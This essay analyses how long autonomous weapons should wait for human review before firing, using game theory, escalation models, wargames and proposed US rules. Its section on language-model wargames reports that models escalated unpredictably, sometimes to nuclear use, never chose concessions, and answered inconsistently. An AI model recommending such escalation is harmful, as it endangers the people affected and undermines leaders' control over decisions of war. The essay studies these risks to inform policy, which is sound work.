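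Jervis argues that such dilemmas depend most strongly on how much a state loses if it is exploited. If being the only side to wait meant a loss of 10 instead of 6, a government would need to be 86 percent sure its rival would wait too. If its ships could survive a first hit and the loss fell to 5, 50 percent would be enough. A navy can therefore make its own delay easier to keep by buying tougher ships or spreading them out, even if its rival changes nothing. Jervis adds that a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does instead of acting on the first ambiguous sign of a threat.

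In the chicken table, the same calculation reverses the rule: a government should keep its delay if it is *less* than 67 percent sure that its rival will keep its own. A government that thinks the chances are even should therefore cut its delay in the stag hunt but keep it in chicken. Knowing more about a rival's intentions is thus of limited help to a government that is wrong about accidents.

Acharya and Ramsay show that even a small doubt about which game governments are playing can destroy cooperation. Suppose each government makes its own slightly inaccurate estimate of how dangerous fast weapons are. The game is a stag hunt above some level of danger and a prisoner's dilemma below it.

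A government whose estimate is just above that level thinks there is about an even chance that its rival's estimate is lower, in which case the rival may see a prisoner's dilemma and cut its delay. Keeping the delay takes 67 percent confidence that the rival will keep its own, so the government cuts. A government with a slightly higher estimate can predict this, which gives it a reason to cut, and the same reasoning applies to the next government up. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, this continues without limit, and both sides defect even when each is certain that the game is a stag hunt and that the other knows it too.

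Real officials are unlikely to follow such a long chain of reasoning, and Acharya and Ramsay treat it as a metaphor for leaders' deep fears and suspicions. The first few steps are plausible, though. An admiral can worry that the other side has underestimated the danger of accidents without thinking that it is hostile.

Talking may not help governments cooperate. In their model, cooperation remains impossible if one government can send the other any of a limited number of messages, and in some conditions even if both can send one of two messages. They contrast this with work by Andrew Kydd, who found that states can reduce distrust through gestures that require some sacrifice. A government that keeps a five-second delay while its rival has none is making such a gesture, if the rival can see the delay.

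### When neither side can see the other's setting

A rival often can't tell whether a weapon will wait for human approval before it fires. Altmann and Sauer point out that autonomy may be little more than a checkbox in a weapon's software, and that an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one can look the same from outside. Kendall described an Israeli experiment with a tank that automatically detected incoming fire, turned its turret and aimed its gun, but left a person to pull the trigger. He said it would take "nothing" to automate the shot as well. An observer who saw the turret turn would not know whether the tank needed a person to fire.

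Governments must therefore guess whether a rival waits for review. Suppose a navy thinks there is a 75 percent chance that its rival waits, which would make *k* 0.01, and a 25 percent chance that it doesn't, which would make *k* 0.05. Since the expected loss rises in proportion to *k*, the navy can use the average, 0.02, and its best delay is 2.5 seconds. If it assumes the worst, it uses 0.05 and doesn't wait at all. If the rival does wait, the navy's expected loss is then 2.00 instead of the 1.36 it could have had.

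If a wrong guess could lose the fleet, a planner has good reason to set *L* higher, and doubling *L* shortens the best delay exactly as much as doubling *k*. But a planner who also replaces the average with the assumption that the rival never waits is counting the same risk twice.

In the stag hunt, a government that assumes the worst sets *p* at zero and cuts its delay. If its rival reasons the same way, both lose 4, though both would have preferred to wait and neither intended to exploit the other.

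In a prisoner's dilemma that happens only once, hidden settings change nothing, because both sides cut their delays anyway. But Jervis notes that cutting is no longer the only rational choice if the game repeats indefinitely. Suppose a government that discovers a cut responds by cutting its own delay permanently. The cheater gains 1 each round until its rival finds out, then loses 2 in every later round. The longer detection takes, the more governments must value the future for restraint to be possible. If the rival finds out after one round, the cheater gains nothing overall as long as each round is worth at least a third as much to it as the one before. If detection takes four rounds, each must be worth at least 76 percent as much.

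In Chicken, by contrast, a government that assumes its rival has cut its delay should keep its own. A rival that really has cut its delay wants everyone to know, because a hidden cut can't frighten anyone into keeping their own delay. The Daily Herald reports that Work described the Pentagon's general approach to new capabilities in similar terms at the 2016 event: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." A rival that knows the Pentagon does both can't learn much from either an announcement or silence.

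A government's claim that it has kept its human-review delay is weak evidence that it has. A government that has kept its delay in a stag hunt will say so, but one that has secretly cut its delay in a prisoner's dilemma has every reason to say the same thing. Whether inspections would be more reliable is a separate question.

### Comparison with a race to build AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a similar problem, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between zero and one. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

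The teams also have a level of enmity, *e*. At zero, they don't care who wins. At one, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small reduction in safety raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/*μ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se*. The reduction also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/*n* with *n* teams. Setting the expected gain equal to the expected loss gives a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or full safety if that is more than one.

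With two teams, maximum enmity and *μ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If enmity is halved, both teams choose full safety. With five teams at maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues describe teams reducing their safety little by little in response to each other, much as A and B did with their delays. When *μ* is high, skill decides the race, so teams gain little by cutting safety. Similarly, navies have less reason to cut their delays if sensors and range usually decide their battles.

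But the model fits weapons badly in other respects. Its race ends with one winner, and only the winner's safety level matters. Rival navies meet many times, and either one can cause an accident by acting too quickly. They can also lengthen their delays again later, whereas a team that wins by cutting safety can't rerun the race.

In the model's most surprising result, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if the two teams in the example know their own capabilities, or everyone's. Because the uncertainty here is about capability, the result doesn't show that navies are safer when they can't see each other's delays. A hidden delay is more like a hidden safety level, and the model has no uncertainty about safety levels, since each team can work out what the others will choose.

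*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) offers a simpler model in which each country's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. If safety slows the growth of capability, each country reduces safety to the lowest feasible level. This result follows almost directly from the formula, because accidents don't reduce security in it. If they did, the race could become a stag hunt or a game of chicken, so the model doesn't show whether fear of accidents would be enough to stop a country from reducing safety.

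In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such races. Participants played in pairs and chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one and paid more immediately, but it added to the player's own risk of a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

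The two main predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent were no more careful than those facing 60 percent, and players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han did find that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option just after their opponent had done so. Players who were ahead also seemed to become more careful, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Neither finding was among the original predictions, so both need repeating.

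If officials behave like these players, they may match a rival's cut in review time when a smaller cut, or none, would serve them better. The players had an easier task in one way, because they could see what their opponent had just done. They also risked setbacks only to themselves, so the experiment can't show whether people would hold back if a hasty choice could start a war.

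## What happens when both sides cut their delays

A government that shortens its review delay accepts more mistaken attacks by its own weapons. If its rival does the same, one side's weapons can respond to a mistaken attack by the other's before anyone has noticed the mistake.

### From a false alarm to an exchange of fire

Suppose ships A and B are shadowing each other 9 km apart during a crisis, and both have cut their review delays to half a second. Low sun glints off the water beside B, and A's infrared sensor classifies the flash as a missile launch. Half a second later, A's system fires at B. B's radar detects the missile almost at once, and B's system fires back after another half second. When A's operator first looks up at the screen, it already shows a real missile approaching.

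This second alarm is correct, so even a careful review by A's operator will confirm that B has fired. To stop the exchange, the operator would have to realize that B was responding to A's mistake and decide not to fire back, all in less than ten seconds. B's operator is in a worse position, because A really did attack and nothing on B's screen shows that it was an accident. The software misidentified something only once, and only a review before the first shot could have caught that error.

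Altmann and Sauer, writing about drone swarms, list sun glint, an opponent's sudden move and a simple malfunction as possible triggers. They add that militaries can't test or train for these encounters beforehand. A navy can run its software against a model of its rival's, but it has to guess what the rival's software will do.

American and Soviet warning systems gave several false alarms of nuclear attack during and after the Cold War. The causes ranged from sunlight on clouds to a training tape loaded by accident. Each time, people checked the warning and did not retaliate. Altmann and Sauer point out that people had time to check because ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours.

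### How many shots before someone intervenes

The number of shots two automated ships exchange depends on both their delays. Suppose that every shot draws one in reply, that both ships stay afloat, and that officers stop the firing after 60 seconds. If A waits *a* seconds before each shot and B waits *b*, a round of one shot from each side takes *a* + *b* seconds, so there is time for 60/(*a* + *b*) rounds.

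| Review delays | Length of a round | Rounds in 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait half a second | 1 s | 60 |
| A waits five seconds, B half a second | 5.5 s | About 11 |
| Both wait five seconds | 10 s | 6 |

A's delay alone prevents 49 of the 60 rounds, and B's prevents only five more. When two sides take turns, the slower one limits how fast they exchange fire. Waiting doesn't put A behind, because B fires only in reply, and each ship fires about 11 shots. So a government has a reason to wait even if it can't persuade its rival to do the same.

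The delay also gives A's operator about ten chances to hold fire. If the operator has a one-in-five probability of holding fire each time, the exchange has about an 11 percent chance of still going on when the officers step in. One in five may be too high, since the incoming missiles are real by then. An operator who has just decided to fire back will probably decide the same thing five seconds later.

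This result fails if B doesn't take turns. Suppose B's system, once attacked, fires every half second whatever A does. In 60 seconds, B launches 120 missiles and A launches 12, so A's delay has slowed only A. If B instead launches everything it has in reply to A's first shot, A's delay doesn't slow the exchange at all. A side that expects to lose its launchers has good reason to fire this way. Altmann and Sauer call this a "use-them-or-lose-them situation."

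With larger forces, each shot can also draw more than one reply. Suppose each side has 100 missiles spread across many launchers, and every shot draws two replies. If both sides wait half a second before each reply, B runs out of missiles 3.5 seconds after A's mistake. If A waits five seconds instead, B runs out after 17 seconds, and if both sides wait five seconds, after 35. The longer delays give officers more time to intervene, but officers who need a minute are too late in every case.

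Distance has the opposite effect. If each ship replies only after the other's missile arrives, and each missile takes ten seconds to get there, a round takes 21 seconds even with half-second delays. The ships have time for about three rounds, and five-second delays on both sides would still leave time for two.

### Arms races and the fear of losing quickly

Altmann and Sauer argue that autonomous weapons would bring both an arms race and more dangerous crises. They expect the race to move fast because autonomy is mostly software, which rivals can copy or steal, while a nuclear program needs unusual materials and a huge state effort. They report that the number of countries developing armed drones rose from two in 2001 to ten in 2016, and they think any such country could obtain some kind of autonomous weapon.

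A race to shorten review delays could move even faster than a race to build missiles, because the delay is only a setting, but it would also be easier to undo.

Altmann and Sauer use a Cold War test from the US Office of Technology Assessment, which counts a weapon as destabilizing in a crisis if it gives leaders a strong reason to attack before they have time to collect reliable information. They think swarms of autonomous drones would be destabilizing even without accidents. Swarms put no pilots at risk, cost little to lose, and can attack from many directions at once. In 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 small drones called Perdix. A government might fear that a swarm could damage its radars, command posts or nuclear launchers, even if its rival had little confidence in such an attack.

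Altmann and Sauer base their case on logic and Cold War history. The war in Ukraine, where both sides have given their drones more autonomy, fits their claims about arms races. It can't test their claims about crises, because the war was already under way when most of these drones arrived.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked at the Pentagon, examined speed in a 2019 article, "When Speed Kills." According to *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, GovAI's summary of a talk on the same subject, he focuses on how autonomous weapons can operate faster and can leave people with less control over battlefield choices.

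In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) applies the argument about speed to nuclear powers. A government may fear losing a conventional war so quickly that its leaders have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It might then prepare to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack, or authorize local commanders in advance to launch. Either policy would make it more likely that a nuclear war starts by mistake.

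Even if every conventional weapon worked as intended, the fear of losing quickly would still push leaders toward riskier nuclear plans. A few seconds of human review on a ship would barely change how long a war lasts, since fleets still have to sail and missiles still have to fly. But Horowitz says that perception, rather than reality, influences states here. A government that announces it has removed human review from its weapons may alarm a rival far more than the seconds saved would justify.

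### The stock-market comparison

Writers on autonomous weapons often compare this danger to the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop Again*, say that automated trading systems caused the US stock market to lose around $1 trillion within minutes. Altmann and Sauer write that circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices move too far, then prevented further losses.

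A smaller case is more like that of the two ships. In 2011, two Amazon sellers' pricing programs kept reacting to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. Nobody bought the book, and one of the sellers eventually intervened. Either seller could stop the spiral alone because each program was only responding to the other, much as ship A can slow an exchange in which the ships take turns.

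The comparison shows that programs can together produce results that none of their owners wanted, but it is a poor guide to how a military confrontation would end. A stock exchange can halt all traders at once, so no trader loses by being the only one to stop. As Altmann and Sauer stress, no authority stands above two armies, so each side has to impose a review delay on itself and risk being the only one to pause.

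Market regulators also get far more practice than navies do. Altmann and Sauer report that small crashes and interventions happened daily, and regulators improved their safeguards after 2010. Rival warships rarely meet with both in automatic mode, and a navy can't undo a missile strike the way an exchange can cancel a bad trade.

### Wargames with human players

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes the best-known wargame on machine speed. The players commanded forces that included autonomous systems and could choose how much autonomy to give them. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation.

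Players also switched their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve. This is risky because a rival may not notice the change, and the change makes an accidental shot more likely either way. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

Of the games discussed here, RAND's comes closest to testing speed, though it did not measure how much each second of delay mattered. In any such game, the designers decide how the machines behave, so the result depends partly on their assumptions. RAND calls the study exploratory. A single wargame can show how escalation could happen, but not how often it would.

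*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared 107 national security experts with language models playing the same roles in a fictional crisis between the US and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario altered their responses. These findings are about what models choose, whereas ships A and B got into trouble because of how fast their weapons reacted.

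### Wargames with language models

Most of the recent experiments use language models as players. None of them varied how many seconds a player had to react, so they can help answer whether a model would give leaders dangerous advice, but not whether a half-second delay is more dangerous than a five-second one. A language model is also unlikely to be chosen to control a ship's gun, which needs simpler and faster software.

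Rivera and colleagues started much of this work in 2024 with five models that developers have since replaced. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes the design, in which eight copies of a model each played a country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to starting a conflict. In a brief for Stanford's HAI institute, the researchers report that all five models escalated unpredictably and that some runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The most erratic model was the only one whose developers had not trained it on human feedback.

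Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate test in *AI Arms and Influence*. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, led rival nuclear powers through 21 games, including one in which each model played itself. Each turn, both leaders assessed the crisis, predicted the other's move, announced an intention, and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war, which Payne scores at 1,000.

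Payne also built accidents into the simulation, which occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one. Only that model was told it was an accident. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because of such an accident, though it had already made the extreme choices of a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Both games ended on that turn, so the model could not explain the accident.

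The accidents in Payne's games resemble ship A's mistaken shot because the opponent sees an attack and can't tell that it was unintended. But they provide little evidence about review, because the simulation introduced them after the model had finished deciding.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with an explicit deadline. In games without one, its highest action was typically around 175 on Payne's scale, the level of nuclear threats. In games with a deadline it was around 900, and the model used at least tactical nuclear weapons in every one. The deadlines limited how many turns a model had to win, not how long it could think about each turn. Payne also used different scenarios for the two kinds of game, which may account for some of the difference.

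No model chose any of the eight available concessions in any game, however badly it was losing. If a military relied on such a model during an accidental exchange of fire, the model might recommend shooting less, but these games give little reason to expect it to recommend backing down.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested many more decisions than a game would allow, but without the back-and-forth between players. It gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons from 8 percent of the time (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM). Seven of the eight did so most often when advising North Korea.

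The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for just 43 percent of the escalation questions, even though only the order of the options changed. A military that tested a model once and liked its answer could get a different one in a crisis.

The language a model reasons in can also affect its choices. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same nine rounds of rising tension between two invented countries and asked each for the final move. According to Jensen and colleagues, some of the models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

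League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, doubt that these results reveal a fixed tendency in the models. In their own game, two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute found ways to avoid war, even after one, Red, gained new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

The researchers ran each version only a few times, and their game also let players write their own moves instead of picking from a menu, so they don't claim to know what made the difference. If they are right about goals, it would matter for simpler weapons too. When software's only goal is to protect a ship, the risk that returning fire will start a war won't be considered unless someone programs the software to account for it or leaves that judgment to a person.

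One reason to keep using human players in wargames, according to a War on the Rocks article, is that they can explain afterward how and why they made their decisions. There is still no experiment that gives human crews the same false alarm with different review delays and measures how often each delay ends in an exchange of fire.

### Why nuclear powers might hold back

Horowitz is less pessimistic than Altmann and Sauer. He argues that a nuclear power's willingness to automate dangerously depends mainly on how confident it is in its second strike, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that is sure its submarines would survive has little to gain from software that launches faster but might fail. North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted because their forces are more vulnerable.

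Armed forces also have selfish reasons for caution. They want weapons that work, and leaders want to decide for themselves whether to escalate. Horowitz adds that countries already plan for the possibility of losing a conventional war, so a quick defeat would not necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence.

Automation could even give leaders more time. Suppose a missile will arrive in ten minutes and analysts need eight minutes to confirm the launch. If software cut that to three, leaders would have seven minutes to decide instead of two. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, similarly expect well-used automation to reduce accidents and allow more time in a crisis. But they warn that automation bias and fighting at machine speed could increase the risk of unintended escalation.

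Whether this happens depends on how much people trust the software. Horowitz expects people to trust a new military technology too much at first, then too little, and finally about as much as its quality warrants. He considers the early period of overconfidence the most dangerous. Too little trust is also a risk, because a military might reject software that would have exposed a false warning.

Horowitz admits that there isn't enough evidence for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability. His argument is also more reassuring about nuclear launches than about ships A and B. Navies already use automatic modes against missiles, and submarines in another ocean would do little to reassure a captain who may lose the ship in ten seconds. Confidence in those submarines would matter more afterward, when the two governments decide whether an exchange of fire has to lead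 to war.

### Automatic retaliation as a threat

The best-known case of a person overruling a machine's warning happened just after midnight on September 26, 1983. A siren went off in a Soviet bunker, and the word "Launch" appeared on the watch officer's screen (World Economic Forum, 2018). The computers indicated an American nuclear attack. The officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a malfunction.

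Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the computer. That is hard to know, because his superiors would still have had to decide what to do. The case still shows how much depends on a person's willingness to doubt the system, and Horowitz worries that automation bias could make a future officer trust the computer.

The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a system that could help launch a retaliatory strike if the country's leaders were dead. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it. In most accounts, according to Horowitz, Perimeter would contact the General Staff after detecting a nuclear attack and wait for an answer. If none came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to strike.

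Perimeter therefore also had a delay, but it treated silence as permission, whereas a system with a human in the loop does nothing if nobody answers. Perimeter's rule makes sense if silence most likely means the leaders are dead, but it is very dangerous if a cable has broken and the reported attack is another false alarm.

An attacker threatened with automatic retaliation knows that killing the other side's leaders will not prevent it. The arrangement may also calm those leaders, who have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning if they know that retaliation will follow even if they die. War on the Rocks makes a similar point about giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, which could discourage an attack by making retaliation more certain but could also lead to an accidental launch.

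Schwartz and Horowitz theorize that a country can also use automated launch to coerce others, much as some countries use trade. According to Payne, experiments suggest that a nuclear threat can be more believable when an automated system backs it, because people have less control over whether it is carried out. These experiments tested how people view such threats and didn't measure how often the machines would make mistakes.

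Another War on the Rocks article argues that the United States may need an automated system that carries out responses leaders chose in advance, because faster weapons leave leaders too little time to decide. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a country faces a 1 percent chance of deliberate nuclear attack each year, and an automated system would halve it. The system would make nuclear war less likely only if its chance of launching by mistake were below 0.5 percent a year, or about once in 200 years.

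No government could easily prove that a system meets this standard. As Horowitz points out, there is no large set of real nuclear attacks to train warning software on, so developers would have to use simulated ones. Cold War warning systems also produced several false alarms in far less than 200 years. A system like Perimeter might not have launched in response, because it also checked whether the General Staff could still answer, but a system that launched on a warning alone might have.

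Ships A and B present the same choice on a smaller scale. If B's captain announces that B's weapons will fire back within half a second, A's captain has a good reason not to order an attack. But the threat could not have prevented the first shot, because sunlight on the water set it off, not an order from A's captain.

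## Changing the delay with the circumstances

A five-second review is too long for a ship with a missile two seconds away, and probably too short for a drone operator who sees a man in a busy street carrying a long tube. A military that faces both situations needs a way to change the delay, and it must decide in advance who may change it and on what evidence.

### What should lengthen or shorten the delay

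ARI would let commanders require more than five seconds when an action is hard to reverse, when many civilians are nearby, or when the type of target is especially ambiguous. The table lists other circumstances.

| Circumstance | Effect on the delay | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker will arrive soon | Shorter | Review is useless after the last useful shot |
| Many targets arrive together | Shorter for each, unless more people review | The operators have to divide the same seconds |
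| The target is a person, not a munition | Longer | A person may be a civilian or trying to surrender |
| Civilians are nearby | Longer | A mistake costs more |
| The crew can undo the action | Shorter | Someone can correct a mistake afterward |
| The system is unreliable in that setting | Longer | More of its recommendations are wrong |
| The link is weak | Start the review earlier | The connection may drop before the operator finishes |
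| The encounter is in a crisis, not open war | Longer | Fewer contacts are hostile, and a mistake could start a war |

The best delay can differ greatly between crisis and war even if nobody changes the software. The system in the earlier illustration judges 98.8 percent of boats correctly. In a crisis, when 10 boats in every 1,000 are attackers, about 55 percent of its recommendations to fire are wrong. In a war that has driven most civilian traffic away, 500 in every 1,000 might be attackers, and only 1.2 percent of the recommendations would be wrong. If the other values in the best-delay formula stay as they were originally, the best delay is 14.5 seconds in the crisis and 3.1 seconds in the war.

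Some circumstances are reasons both to shorten the delay and to lengthen it. When thirty missiles appear on radar at once, there is very little time to respond, but in peacetime the reading may also be a radar fault.

Three invented cases show how different rules would work:

- Six missiles approach a warship. The decision window for each is eight seconds, and the ship has one operator to review them.
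- A drone over an empty plain finds five tanks, which will reach a forest in four minutes.
- A drone over a city sees a man with a tube on his shoulder, which the software classifies as a rocket launcher. He will enter a building in 20 seconds, and there are people on the sidewalk.

### A fixed minimum with exceptions

ARI's five-second minimum applies unless the system belongs to an excluded class or a commander has waived the minimum for the mission. A waiver requires notice to Congress, which ARI compares to existing rules for cyber operations and covert action. ARI wants the default to make whoever removes the human review justify doing so.

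The excluded class is hard to define. Supervisors of Aegis and Patriot have windows "in the low single-digit seconds," according to ARI, so the systems could not always meet a five-second minimum. ARI would exclude shots at incoming munitions, but both systems also shoot at crewed aircraft. If the rule excludes Patriot altogether, Patriot can fire at these aircraft without any required delay. If the rule excludes only shots at missiles, it depends on software to distinguish missiles from aircraft, and Patriot's software mistook a British Tornado for a missile in 2003.

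H.R. 9729, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, does not set a review time in seconds. It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any decision to use an autonomous or AI-enabled system to kill intentionally. Approval means a person must authorize the shot after the system recommends it, while oversight might mean only that a supervisor can intervene. In Small Wars Journal, Wesley and Poynton interpret the wording as allowing human judgment at different points in the chain of command.

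For the first five years, someone would also have to verify each target using a source not generated solely by AI. This could take much longer than five seconds if the operator has to find a picture from another sensor. It would also help an operator with a misleading display more than a delay alone would.

The bill exempts US missile defenses and other defensive systems designed to engage "missiles, munitions, or other weapons" used against the United States or its forces. A lawyer could read "other weapons" broadly. A boat packed with explosives is arguably a weapon and a fishing boat is not, so whether a ship's gun is exempt could depend on which kind of boat is approaching, and the operator needs time to determine that.

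Exempt systems are also not subject to the bill's requirement to identify who is responsible for authorizing, supervising and stopping an attack. The Pentagon could assign that responsibility before a battle, so the need for speed does not justify dropping the requirement. The Pentagon's own directive would still apply. Another bill, the HALO Act, exempts cyber capabilities and mines as well as certain defensive systems, according to The Debrief.

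The U.S. House record lists H.R. 9729 as introduced on July 16, 2026, and referred to the Armed Services Committee. The next Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If Congress has not passed the bill by then, it will lapse, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

Parts of it could also become law through the annual defense bill. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes a similar duty to identify responsible commanders from the House's draft. The House passed its version on July 22, eight days after a Senate vote to begin debate failed (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). In mid-November the two chambers still had to negotiate a final text (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026).

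In the invented cases, the warship is exempt under both ARI's rule and H.R. 9729 and can fire at once. ARI's five seconds would take about 2 percent of the four minutes available against the tanks. But the drone over the city would wait the same five seconds, and H.R. 9729 would require the same verification for the tanks and the city. A fixed minimum relies on commanders to add time in the harder cases, when they may also be under the most pressure to strike.

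### Operating modes

Crews on warships and in air-defense units already change how much a person does by switching modes. They pick a mode based on the expected threat and their orders, and switch again when the threat changes.

Aegis has four settings, according to Scharre. In manual, the crew directs each engagement. In semi-automatic, the system works out how to hit the target and a person decides whether to fire. Auto SM automates more of the steps but still needs a person to act before the launch. Aegis fires by itself only in Auto-Special, where it engages anything that meets criteria the crew has entered unless someone stops it. Patriot crews can also use automatic mode for one type of target, as the batteries in the F-18 incident did for ballistic missiles.

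Weapons-control orders determine how sure a crew must be that a target is hostile before firing. Under "weapons hold," US air-defense units fire only in self-defense or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight," they fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free," they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly.

A crew may not fire on an unidentified aircraft under "weapons tight" but may under "weapons free," even if it takes equally long to decide. These orders work more like a required level of confidence than a required delay. A battery in automatic mode under "weapons tight" can still fire instantly at an airliner that the software has wrongly classified as hostile.

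Modes suit the warship well because its captain can choose automatic fire against fast, low objects from the threatened direction and require approval for everything else. Over the plain, an operator in semi-automatic mode could spend ten seconds on each of the five tanks and use only 50 seconds of the four minutes. The drone over the city should probably have no automatic mode, so that its crew can't select one by mistake.

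Switching modes takes time too. If the captain needs ten seconds to recognize a raid and order automatic fire, the order comes too late for the eight-second window. The captain then has to switch to automatic mode in response to a warning, before any missile appears, and may leave the ship in that mode for hours while airliners and friendly aircraft pass by.

### Judgment given in advance

A commander can also do much of the review before the weapon leaves. In Wesley and Poynton's example, a commander authorizes attacks on armored vehicles in a defined area for an hour. Some writers call a formal version of this an "advance control directive," after the advance care directives that patients sign in case they later can't speak for themselves.

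For the tanks, a directive might allow up to five shots at tanks inside a ten-kilometer square between 2 and 3 p.m. It might require the drone to hold fire if an unrecognized vehicle comes within 200 meters of the target, or if its camera and radar give conflicting readings. The commander would base these limits on intelligence about the area and its traffic. Before each shot, the software would check every condition and record the result, and a supervisor could still end the mission. Wesley and Poynton likewise want commanders to preserve an audit trail and keep the power to end an operation.

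The time limit matters because the area can change. Suppose civilian vehicles stray into the square at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance that at least one appears is about 10 percent in a one-hour mission and 70 percent in a 12-hour mission.

A weapon can also stay within every limit and still do something its commander would have stopped. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli, who studies how to govern the authority of autonomous systems, warns that steps that each look permissible can add up to serious harm. The drone might follow a tank across the whole square and attack it beside a farmhouse at the edge. A directive could prevent this by limiting how far the drone may pursue a target, but only if the commander thinks to include that limit. An abort condition doesn't help if the software can't detect the event that should trigger it,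 such as a crew trying to surrender.

On the warship, the criteria for Auto-Special already act as a short directive. The captain might authorize the system, for two hours, to fire at anything flying toward the ship below 50 meters and faster than 250 meters per second. This would rule out an airliner at its normal altitude, as long as the radar measures height correctly.

Judging targets in advance works worst in cities. A target description such as "a man with a weapon" also fits a police officer or a soldier who is about to surrender. A commander can't safely approve an attack on a person nobody has seen yet, though they can forbid attacks near a school in advance.

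### A delay that software calculates

Oktenli proposes that a weapon wait for a limited time before any high-stakes action and abort if no authorization arrives. Under his scheme, the system could move or collect more sensor data on its own, but a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's approval. It would also hand over to a person when trust in its inputs dropped or when its proposed action did not match its own assessment.

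The check on permission would be outside the AI, preferably in hardware, so that an enemy who fools the AI can't also make it fire without permission. Oktenli gives no test results, so it is unclear how well this would work in combat.

Software could go further and calculate the length of the hold for each recommendation:

1. Estimate the time left for a useful shot, with a safety margin.
2. Estimate the chance that the recommendation is wrong, using tests in similar conditions.
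3. Calculate the best delay from that chance and from costs that commanders have set beforehand.
4. Wait that long if there is time. If there isn't, do what the commander has chosen for that type of target, which may be to fire, hold fire or hand over to a person.

The next table applies the best-delay formula to the three cases. The review curve is the same as before, and all the values are invented.

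| | Missiles at the ship | Tanks on the plain | Man in the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the recommendation is wrong | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Cost of a wrong engagement | 100 | 20 | 500 |
| Loss if a real enemy gets through or escapes | 300 | 5 | 5 |
| Added risk of that per second | 3% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Best delay | 0 s | 11.5 s | 16.4 s |
| Expected loss at that delay | 2.0 | 0.4 | 16.0 |
| Expected loss if the weapon never fires | 294 | 4.8 | 4.5 |

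The ship should fire at once, and the drone over the tanks has plenty of time for its 11.5-second delay. The delay for the man in the city just fits into the 20 seconds before he enters the building. But even after that review, firing has an expected loss of 16, against 4.5 for letting him go, because 30 percent of wrong recommendations get past any amount of review. Firing becomes the better choice only if the chance of error falls below about 2.7 percent. A person therefore has to decide whether the evidence justifies firing at all, as well as how long to wait.

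Overconfident software is a serious problem for this method. If the software estimates its chance of error at a tenth of the true figure, the formula takes 6.9 seconds off the delay, which for the tanks would cut it from 11.5 seconds to 4.6. The operator would have the least time to check the wrong recommendations in which the software was most confident.

It would help to calculate the delay from error rates in realistic tests, instead of the system's own confidence score, and to set a fixed minimum. The software could also lengthen the delay when two sensors give conflicting readings. ARI wants every military AI system to come with a "model card" that lists the gaps in its training data and the settings where it should not be used. In those settings, the software could default to a long delay or to holding fire.

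Changing the delay with the circumstances depends on good testing. The Senate committee's version of the defense bill would have the Pentagon's operational test office check that these systems work in realistic conditions against adaptive enemies. Arms Control Today reports that this year's Pentagon budget request cut the office's proposed funding by two-thirds.

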